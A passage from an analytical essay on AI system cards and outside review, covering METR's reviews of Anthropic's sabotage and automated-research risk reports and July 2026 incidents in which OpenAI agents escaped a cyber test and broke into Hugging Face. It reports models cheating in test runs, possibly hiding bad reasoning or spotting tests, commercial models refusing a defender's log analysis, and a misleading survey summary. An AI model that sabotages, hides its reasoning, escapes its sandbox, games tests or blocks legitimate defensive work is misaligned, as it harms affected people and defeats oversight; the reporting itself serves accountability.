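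Readers also learn little about who ran the tests and on what terms. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, giving each 0, 1 or 2 points for several kinds of information. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the testers examined and 1.15 for how they did it, but only 0.35 for the testers' access and resources and 0.15 for "integrity", which covers how the testers were selected and who paid them. Only 3 of the 20 reports had anything on integrity, and those tended to describe the people who supplied human comparison scores rather than the main testing team.

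Outside evaluators left this out too. All seven reports in the sample by METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute scored zero for integrity. None of the 20 reports stated what change to the model would make its results out of date, although developers update their models often. The scores measure how much a report disclosed, not how good the tests were, so an evaluator could get full marks for the item on review by explaining why nobody had reviewed its work.

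### From test result to "safe enough"

A reader who trusts every number in a system card may still be unable to see why the results show that a model is safe to release. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025) that developers mostly reported the results of their tests for dangerous abilities without explaining why those results indicated safety. The post introduced a site about these tests, and he believed the site was "approximately the only analysis" of them.

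In its account of biological risk from its model o3, for example, OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. The model did so well on one that OpenAI said the test was nearing saturation, the point at which a test is too easy to tell strong models apart. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI said its models were close to giving beginners significant help with making biological weapons of kinds that already exist. That would have put them over its High threshold, but OpenAI concluded that o3 was still below it.

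OpenAI may have had a good reason for its conclusion, since high scores on written questions don't prove that a model helps in the laboratory. But Stein-Perlman complained that OpenAI neither explained how it had reached that conclusion nor said what results would have changed it. If OpenAI had published its reasoning, an outside virologist might well have disagreed with it.

Stein-Perlman also thought that many of the scores were too low because of poor elicitation. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. When it recalculated the result to give the model several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72. Other researchers reran some of Meta's cyberattack tests with better methods, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's conclusion that its model lacked dangerous cyber abilities turned out to be right, but its tests hadn't justified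 that conclusion. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that he had cherry-picked his examples of bad elicitation, so they show that a published score can be badly wrong, but not how often this happens.

Some 2026 cards connect results to conclusions better. In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reasoned that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which was already public. Anthropic had judged Fable 5 to pose a very low risk of misalignment, and it said Opus 5 showed no new worrying properties related to misalignment. A critic can challenge this argument, for example by finding something dangerous that Opus 5 does better than Fable 5.

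In 2025 Stein-Perlman objected to Anthropic's repeated observation that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4. Anthropic thought Opus 4 might be dangerous, so the comparison was little evidence that Sonnet 4 was safe. Comparing Opus 5 with Fable 5, a model already judged low-risk, is more informative. But any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 also affects the assessment of Opus 5, and a reader who wants to look for one has to go back to the 319-page card.

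Readers can check only part of that card. Simula found that some of the card's headline results depended on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. Simula also noted that this is common across the industry, and that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI or Google about how its models compared and about contamination (when a model has seen test answers during training). Outsiders can't rerun some other evidence, such as the survey of its own staff that Anthropic used in assessing Claude Opus 4.6.

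Stein-Perlman's request that the company say what result would change its mind is still mostly unmet. In November 2026, Mowshowitz was asking Anthropic to name such a result for the biology exercise with Mythos 5.2.

### What the safety grades measure

Few people will read even one of these cards, so rankings of developers are appealing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. For the summer edition, the institute's staff gathered public evidence up to June 3 and answers to a survey that five of the companies completed. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then across the areas.

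Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28, which is listed as a C in the main table and a C+ in the text. Google DeepMind scored 2.01, a C. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed.

None of the nine scored above C+ on risk assessment. The reviewers found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the model under review. Such a trial compares people who have the model's help with people who don't, so it comes much closer to showing whether a novice would benefit than a written test does. Almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its tests. Only OpenAI explained how outside testing fitted in with its internal use of a model, and it disclosed that the testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use.

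Grades for information sharing were higher, with a B+ for Anthropic and a B- for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But the ten indicators in this area cover much more than system cards. A company that published all its test logs could still lose marks for its stance on AI legislation, or for not endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and controllable.

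The institute concedes that it can't verify companies' claims and must assume official reports are true. It also finds it hard to distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. The index is useful for comparing what companies publish, but a developer that reported a false score would probably get credit for reporting it. Readers can't tell how much the seven experts disagreed, because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

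### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing card

A reader can show that a system card is missing much more easily than that it is wrong. On March 25, 2025, Google released an "experimental" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, free to anyone, without publishing anything about safety testing. According to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, Google's head of product for Gemini said on April 3 that there was no model card because Google considered the release experimental.

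Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compared the missing report with Google's earlier promises. At the White House in 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the best existing models. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, it promised transparency about its risk assessments and any outside involvement in them. Google told the reporters that it had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". It did not answer when they asked whether government testers in the UK or the US had examined the model.

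Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared on April 16 and had six pages. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". He thought the missing results suggested that Google hadn't finished testing, though he allowed that it might have finished but now held back results until a model's full release (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). He couldn't tell from the card which explanation was right.

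Google called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate". Its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised a detailed technical report once per model family, after the 2.5 series became generally available, and separate reports on dangerous abilities. A longer report followed in late June.

The dispute then moved to the UK Parliament. On July 7, a minister answered a question about Google's compliance by saying that the government expected everyone who had signed the Seoul commitments to stand by them, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). On August 29, 60 lawmakers signed an open letter published by PauseAI, Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a set timeline, and to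 name its outside testers and say when they tested.

Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". But TIME reported that the institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release. Both statements can be true, but many people who read only Google's would have assumed that the institute tested the model before its release.

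The critics could make their case without knowing virology or seeing Google's files. They had written promises and a release date, and anyone could see that there was no card. Their claim was therefore exoteric in Goldman's terms, though checking it did not show whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. Google's defense depended on words such as "experimental" and "preview", so the lawmakers were right to ask for a definition of deployment. The lawmakers probably also had some effect on Google, but it is hard to say how much, because the company had already said on April 2 that a card was coming.

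OpenAI's GPT-4.1 is a similar case from the same spring. OpenAI decided not to publish a safety report because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", meaning OpenAI's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. But the company also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which OpenAI's tests had placed below its danger thresholds. Outsiders could point out the tension between these statements, but they couldn't tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed a threshold.

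### Why developers leave things out

The promises Google signed had exceptions. At the White House, companies agreed to publish tests of dangerous abilities only to the extent that it was responsible to do so. The Seoul commitments let them withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal more sensitive commercial information than the benefit to society justified. In those cases, the companies were supposed to share more with their own governments.

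Brundage and colleagues accept that some details should stay confidential and argue for outside audits partly because publication can never cover everything. Companies also have scientific reasons to withhold details. If Larkspur published its 100 virology questions, later models might train on them, which would make the test useless.

Some omissions have more ordinary causes. One of the ten experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed said report writers sometimes leave out how they chose and trained evaluators because they run out of time, or because they think the technical details are enough to show the quality of the work. Outsiders seldom learn which reason applied, because the people who would know are mostly insiders, such as David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's cards.

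These reasons justify withholding test questions, model answers and perhaps a model's architecture. They are much weaker reasons for omitting how many attempts a model had, who paid the testers, or which result would have led to stronger safeguards. For example, disclosing that Larkspur would have added filters at a score of 50 would not help anyone grow a virus.

A developer could describe a set of results that would have changed its conclusion, even if it weighs many tests together and can't reduce the decision to one number. Stein-Perlman thought this kind of explanation should be easy to provide, whereas better elicitation and outside accountability would take more resources.

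### Do longer cards help critics?

Critics can only use what a developer discloses, which is the best argument for long cards. In the original Fable 5 card, Anthropic disclosed that the model would limit its help with building frontier AI models, and that users would not be able to see when this happened. Someone posted the card on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and within an hour a commenter had picked out that passage.

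Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic revised it to describe a different safeguard, which hands such requests to an Opus model. The company wrote that the safeguard no longer differed in nature from Fable 5's others. The timing doesn't prove that criticism caused the change. But users would have had great difficulty discovering an invisible safeguard on their own, and Anthropic could have left it out of the card.

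Longer system cards contain more mistakes that someone can catch. In April 2026, a day after publishing its card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that had come from Claude Opus 4.6 and corrected figures labeled with the wrong model's name. It also updated its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match the latest version of that group's report. Someone with only the card couldn't have known that this account was out of date.

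On the opposite view, long cards bury what matters. Reading 319 pages at two minutes each takes more than ten hours, and Anthropic published further cards on July 24 and September 1. Even Mowshowitz, who reads these documents regularly, wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that at that length "you have to say 'okay sure'" and skip things. His September review, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, focused on what had changed. That is a sensible use of limited time, but if everyone does it, a flaw missed in the first card will probably remain in the next one.

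Officials have even less time. Experts told Staufer and colleagues that policymakers often read evaluation reports only at a high level, and that the reports' main users are other evaluators. Shen et al. (2026) see a similar problem in laws that require developers to publish summaries of their training data. They compare these summaries to nutrition labels, which can be accurate without changing what anyone does.

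AI makes long documents easier to search. Mowshowitz tells readers who get confused to ask a model, and two of the three he suggests are Anthropic's own. A model can look for contradictions across several cards in minutes, but it can't supply a threshold or a test log that the developer left out.

On balance, long cards seem to help critics, because a few careful readers find things that everyone else can then use. This benefit is fragile because it depends on those few readers continuing to do tedious work. Length also does little to fill the most serious gaps, such as Larkspur's number of attempts, its testers' pay and its decision rule, which the company could state in half a page.

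There is reason to expect system cards to get worse. As development speeds up, companies may test early versions of a model instead of the one they release, and may have barely adequate AI systems write the cards. Companies will also have more secrets to protect. Most importantly, if models become more dangerous and governments more willing to intervene, an honest account of the risk could hurt a company much more than it does now, which would give developers a stronger motive to mislead the public and even their own employees.

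This is a forecast, and there are reasons it could be wrong. AI could run more experiments and check more transcripts than any human team, and companies may put more effort into system cards as the stakes rise. So far, Anthropic's cards have grown longer and its explanations somewhat clearer, while xAI received a D- for risk assessment in the summer index.

However system cards change, outsiders can check whether each conclusion follows from the evidence, look for other explanations of a result, and ask the people who designed a test whether the developer interpreted it correctly. When a claim depends on private data, they can also press the developer to show transcripts and code to a trusted third party.

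A developer that gets bad press for a sloppy system card, while a rival gets none for publishing nothing, may disclose less next time. When a company admits to a mistake in training or a missing filter, critics can reduce this risk by asking every other developer whether the same thing happened there and reporting which ones refuse to answer.

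## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them

Between October 2025 and May 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR published three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, each based partly on private material that Anthropic let it read. METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion every time. But it found some of the reasoning weak, and in the third review it said that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to support the conclusion.

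### October 2025: a practice run

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, described their document as practice for duties that Anthropic's scaling policy might later impose. It covered Claude Opus 4 and argued that the same conclusions held for Opus 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful action by the model itself that makes a later catastrophe more likely, such as corrupting safety research. Anthropic put the risk at very low but not fully negligible, for three reasons:

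- Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of work on its own.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the private evidence behind METR's assessment. Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal team, sample data from its alignment tests, and its reasons for deciding that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. It also let METR talk to Apollo Research, another evaluator, about tests of an early version of the model.

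METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR wanted to rely on and asked whether each was true. One was that METR knew about every unusual tool or ability the model had. Another was that Anthropic had not penalized the model during training for writing down suspicious reasoning. Testers look for signs of bad motives in a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. If training discourages the model from writing those signs down, their absence is weaker evidence that its motives are good.

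Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Someone with only the published documents would have found this error very hard to detect, and Anthropic itself seems to have missed it until METR asked.

METR wanted to check the other answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR completed only one interview before publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, which is mildly reassuring, though one employee can know only part of what a large company does. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models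 to Opus 4. It acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's claims on trust, and that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review.

METR's main objection concerned hidden reasoning. It thought that a model could have bad motives without ever spelling them out, and that Anthropic was too confident that other signs would reveal them. It also thought that Opus 4 might recognize some tests as tests, which would make good behavior in them less informative. Anthropic had cited the fact that users could easily talk Opus 4 past its restrictions as a sign that the model was unreliable at complex work, but METR saw almost no connection between the two. METR also wanted Anthropic to say which evidence would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong. Stein-Perlman had made nearly the same complaint about system cards.

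An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. After both sides made several rounds of revisions, three significant and nine minor issues remained. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 was very low. It also agreed about Opus 4.1, but based on redacted information, so the public has to trust METR's judgment on that part.

### March 2026: Opus 4.6 and sabotage

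METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covers Claude Opus 4.6, whose sabotage risk Anthropic again called very low but not negligible. This time METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, another draft of an internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR thought the five redactions were reasonable, although Anthropic could have published some of the information in one of them with little downside.

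Some of the private answers reassured METR. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power, and told METR the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. A basic manual check suggested that these tasks were no more worrying than the rest, so METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor.

Anthropic had published a worrying score for how well Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. In another answer, it told METR that the experiments behind the score had flaws and that the model's true performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

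METR had two larger criticisms. First, Anthropic relied heavily on artificial scenarios to test the model's behavior, without thoroughly studying how often Opus 4.6 realized they were artificial and whether that changed what it did. Second, Anthropic had little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Its main evidence was a survey in which, it said, "0 of 16 participants" believed that the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR noticed that, according to Anthropic's own system card, three of the 16 had first said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. They changed their answers only after Anthropic contacted them again.

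METR was unsure about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests, partly because METR and others had seen misbehavior that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. In its own tests, for example, METR caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five, although it used different detection methods for the two models. METR still agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, but said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

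### May 2026: the survey of 16 employees

Two months later METR returned to the same survey, because another part of Anthropic's case depended almost entirely on it. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research and development as "very low". The fear is that AI could one day do research fast enough to change a technical field in a short time. Such a system could upset the balance of power within and between countries if people controlled it, or cause a catastrophe directly if it had dangerous goals of its own.

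METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains how Anthropic reached its rating. The argument had roughly four steps:

1. Sixteen employees did not think that Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. The model was therefore not close to automating AI research.
3. AI research serves as an early proxy for other fields, so the model was not close to automating those either.
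4. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was therefore very low.

Anthropic surveyed its employees because Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so they could no longer rule out dangerous abilities. Anthropic could have built harder tests, and METR had argued in March that this was still feasible, but a survey is much quicker.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an L4, Anthropic's grade for an entry-level researcher, within three months. It asked respondents to assume modest improvements to the model's tools and surrounding software. The most reassuring option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which eleven people chose. Anthropic messaged the other five directly and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic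 about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

That sentence was wrong. Anthropic told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question, although the company thought this person "was clearly answering something different". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and that one did not answer. METR had private access but did not know this in March, when the company's summary misled it into writing that all five had changed their answers.

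METR wrote two versions of the May review. In its summary of the original, METR counted the missing answer as a significant problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence. METR dropped that criticism from the main findings of the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the sentence. METR rightly recommends the original, because someone who read only the updated summary would read that METR had no issues with the presentation.

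### What 16 answers could show

The answer options were a more serious problem than the miscount. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that Opus 4.6 would soon replace a researcher had to choose the same answer as someone who thought there was a 45% chance. Even if all 16 had chosen it, the answers alone would not have shown that the chance of crossing a danger threshold within three months was "very low", because they would have fitted any probability from zero to just under 50%. METR suggested adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people write in any percentage.

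The small sample adds some uncertainty. If 17% of a large workforce thought the threshold was within reach, a random sample of 16 would miss all of them with probability 0.83¹⁶, or about 5%. So even a true result of zero out of 16 would be compatible with roughly one employee in six disagreeing. METR considered sample size only a minor issue, which seems right. Sixteen people who had used the model for weeks and could describe where it failed would probably be more informative than 200 who had barely tried it. METR did ask Anthropic to state in future how much access participants had, and for how long.

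METR also objected that Anthropic had followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. This can understate employees' concern even if nobody applies any pressure. Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer, surveys 100 employees, of whom 30 believe its model is close to replacing researchers and 70 don't, and one person in ten in each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Larkspur receives 34 worrying answers, seven of them mistaken. It contacts those 34 people, corrects the seven mistakes and reports 27. It doesn't contact the three worried employees who gave a reassuring answer by mistake. If it had contacted all 100 employees, it would have reported 30.

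Social pressure would make the result worse. If a third of the 27 softened their view while talking to the colleague who ran the survey, Larkspur would report only 18. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured its employees, and rated this issue as minor. But METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it couldn't rule out subtler effects.

The survey's wording could have nudged people in the same direction. Its title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and its opening described it as one of the main inputs for ruling ASL-4 in or out. ASL-4 was a level in Anthropic's policy that required stricter safeguards, so employees knew what a worrying answer might mean for a model their company was about to sell. In the table with the key question, Anthropic also asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought it was reasonable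 to mention the survey's purpose but recommended more neutral wording.

Even careful and honest employees may be bad at this kind of judgment. In a randomized trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them about 19% slower. According to the system card for Opus 4.6, staff estimates of how much the model had raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Differences between people's jobs may explain some of that range, but it is hard to believe they explain all of it.

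METR's trial doesn't show that Anthropic's employees underestimated the model. If people tend to overrate AI's help, a "no" from employees is more reassuring. The wording and the selective follow-up made it less reassuring, and nobody knows which effect was larger. METR was especially doubtful that employees could judge what a model they had not used for long might do with better tools.

A later survey of technical workers by METR (2026) suggests that such answers depend on who is asked. Respondents estimated that AI had roughly doubled the value of their work as of March 2026. METR's staff gave lower estimates than any other group surveyed, perhaps because they had METR's earlier findings in mind.

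People outside METR reacted to similar figures with alarm and disbelief. In a discussion of an Anthropic system card on the forum LessWrong, started by the user wunan, one critic complained that the company had little evidence against an imminent and dramatic speedup in AI research, but also suspected that employees' estimates of their own speedup were inflated. These positions are compatible because an unreliable survey may not show whether AI research is speeding up.

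### The rest of the argument

METR also objected to the reasoning that followed the survey. Even if Opus 4.6 could not fully replace a researcher, partial automation might be dangerous. An AI system could do all the coding, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research. Anthropic could then truthfully say that the model hadn't fully automated AI research, even though progress might already be much faster.

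The third step, from AI research to every other field, had no explicit argument behind it. METR thought AI research would probably be automated before dangerous work in fields such as biology, but it wanted Anthropic to compare the model's performance across fields. METR did not investigate the question in depth because it lacked expertise in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It also did not review the risk report's separate sections on chemical and biological weapons, which might have contained the missing evidence, so the gap was partly due to METR's own limits.

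Anthropic also made a stronger claim in the risk report's summary than in the section that METR reviewed. In the summary, it described the model as "far from" being able to fully automate research in key fields. In the reviewed section, it claimed only that the model was "not at (or very close to)" that point. A survey that can't distinguish a 1% chance from a 45% chance gives some support to the weaker claim but very little to the stronger one.

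### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

METR concluded that the risk was very low but that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. It would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. Anthropic also shared private material that made METR less worried, including results from its internal monitoring for signs of faster progress and examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 made. METR still needed evidence from outside the company.

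That evidence came partly from METR's own tests of Opus 4.6, which included estimates of its time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The rest of the evidence was that the model had been available to the public for months without any credible report that it had automated much of a dangerous field of research.

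Public use is decent evidence for this claim. If Opus 4.6 could do a researcher's job, many customers would have had a strong reason to notice, and some would probably have said so. A company that succeeded might have kept quiet to protect its advantage, so the silence doesn't prove that the model couldn't do it. Still, the silence is more informative about an ability customers would pay for than about a rare disaster.

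But this evidence arrives only after a release. Anthropic didn't have it when deciding to release Opus 4.6, and wouldn't have it for the next model until that model was public too. By the time METR's review appeared on May 8, Anthropic had announced a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR warned that its conclusion didn't apply to that model.

Anthropic's employees were probably right about Opus 4.6, but this doesn't make the survey a good test. A good test would have come out differently if the model had been able to replace researchers. Five of the 16 people initially gave a more worrying answer, and Anthropic's process turned those answers into a unanimous result. All five may have misunderstood the question, but the same process could have produced the same result if some of them had been right.

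### Why ask employees at all?

Employees' opinions still have value. People who use a model all day see it fail on long, messy projects that no benchmark covers. They also know what an entry-level researcher at Anthropic does, while an outside tester can only guess. Collins's work on tacit knowledge suggests that some of what they know will never be written down. Employees can also give an opinion before a model is released, when no public evidence exists.

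Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes a strong case for asking a company's workers how much AI speeds them up. Redwood, an AI safety research organization, considers this speedup one of the most useful things to measure for judging how close AI is to automating AI research. It thinks a survey of employees, managers and leaders would be among the best current ways to measure it, if the survey accurately captured their views. Redwood's impression was that well-informed Anthropic employees thought the speedup from the newer Mythos model was closer to 1.5 times than to four times. If that is right, a headline figure could be very different from what the people who had thought hardest about the question believed.

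METR recommended a larger employee survey with finer answer options and neutral wording, alongside measures that don't depend on opinion, such as how much Anthropic was spending on different inputs to research. In March it had also complained that Anthropic made few predictions that could turn out to be false. If an employee predicts that a model will fail at a specific two-day project next month, others can check whether it does. After a year of such predictions, an outsider would have a track record for judging how reliable they are.

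METR itself later relied on employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team used employee surveys, about 15 interviews, internal performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power, and staffing data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times that pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, so even this much better evidence left a lot of room for judgment.

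METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out alongside that study, covered the company's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but it thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So three months after the May review, a rough survey and a lack of bad news could no longer do much to settle the question.

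The August report also shows how much of an insider's judgment a public summary can leave out. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Anthropic did think its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was probably true, but it hid how close the estimate was to two.

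### Who decides what METR can publish

METR could see private evidence only because it had agreed to keep that evidence secret. METR (2026) describes six internal levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects developers, but it also means few of METR's staff can check a colleague's reading of the most sensitive evidence.

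The developer usually also had some control over what METR published. The terms varied a good deal.

| METR's work | What the developer could do | What changed or stayed private |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, August 2025 (OpenAI) | Review and approve the text | Details of an assurance checklist, longer extracts of the model's reasoning, context on an interim report |
| Pilot sabotage review, October 2025 (Anthropic) | Review the text before publication | No changes |
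| Opus 4.6 sabotage review, March 2026 (Anthropic) | Redact sensitive information or veto the review | METR reworded one minor point |
| Automated research review, May 2026 (Anthropic) | Redact sensitive information or veto the review | No redactions |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) | Redact or anonymize its own information, or leave early without public notice | Some supporting details, not all of them flagged |
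| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, June 2026 (OpenAI) | Review and approve the text | No changes to conclusions |
| Study of research speedup, November 2026 (Anthropic) | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

For the May review, METR and Anthropic had a mutual nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic could redact sensitive information, and METR could tell readers if Anthropic had done so. Because the two were still trying out the process, Anthropic also had a general veto over publication. It used neither power. METR said that in future reviews it aimed to allow redactions but no general veto.

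A veto can affect a review even if nobody uses it, because the reviewer knows that a harsh review may never be published. In the May review, METR stated plainly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, so it doesn't seem to have been intimidated. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if a veto had kept it from appearing. That is a valuable protection against the hidden selection in the example of Larkspur's three reviewers.

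OpenAI's terms were similar in some ways. After the GPT-5 evaluation, METR's Lucas Sato listed what the public version had left out and said that none of it affected METR's conclusions. In its later evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) said that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. The two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says the review led to no changes that it considered problematic. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

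METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered four developers, none of which had the right to approve the public text. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made only small edits in response. But until a company had approved the use of its private information, it could leave the project silently, so if a fifth company had taken part and withdrawn, the public might never have known. By contrast, Anthropic could have blocked the May review but could not easily have hidden that it existed.

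Companies could also redact their private information from the Frontier Risk Report, and METR noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its assessment. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies. Part of the reason was that METR needs good working relationships with the developers it studies. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it still needs access, and critics have raised wider doubts about its independence.

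METR made some uneven progress toward ending vetoes. In October 2026, Anthropic still had a veto over the review of its misalignment section. For the study of research speedup two weeks later, METR describes Anthropic as having only a right to redact non-public information. METR could say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether any finding depended heavily on what was missing.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, and arguably a safety concern too, if faster progress at rival companies is dangerous.

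METR published a table describing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations. In May, METR had seen much less and could publish all of its criticisms, so any reader could follow the argument about the 16 employees and decide whether METR was right. In November, METR had much better evidence, but outsiders had to rely more on its interpretation of that evidence.

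## Two incidents of July 2026: who held the records

In METR's reviews of Anthropic, nearly all the private evidence came from Anthropic itself. In each of two incidents in July 2026, however, an outside organization had its own records. In the first, OpenAI agents (AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves) got out of a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the second, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing it. With their own records, Hugging Face and the institute were in a much stronger position than METR usually is to contest the developer's account, but only on some questions.

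### What Hugging Face worked out by itself

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, announced that an autonomous AI system had got into part of the company's production systems. The company had already collected more than 17,000 recorded events, worked out which credentials the intruder had touched, and closed the security hole. But it didn't know whose model the attacker was using, or even whether it was a commercial model whose restrictions someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable one that had none.

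Hugging Face had to analyze logs of 17,000 events quickly for them to be of much use. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that these were Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines without needing anyone's permission. Hugging Face finished in hours what it thought would usually take days.

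Identifying the culprit took records from both companies. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an alert on July 19 led the company to investigate activity on its internal systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to get the credentials revoked and learned that they already had been, as Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face also said that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. It therefore had a clue to the culprit, though its July 16 disclosure gave no sign that it had recognized one. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

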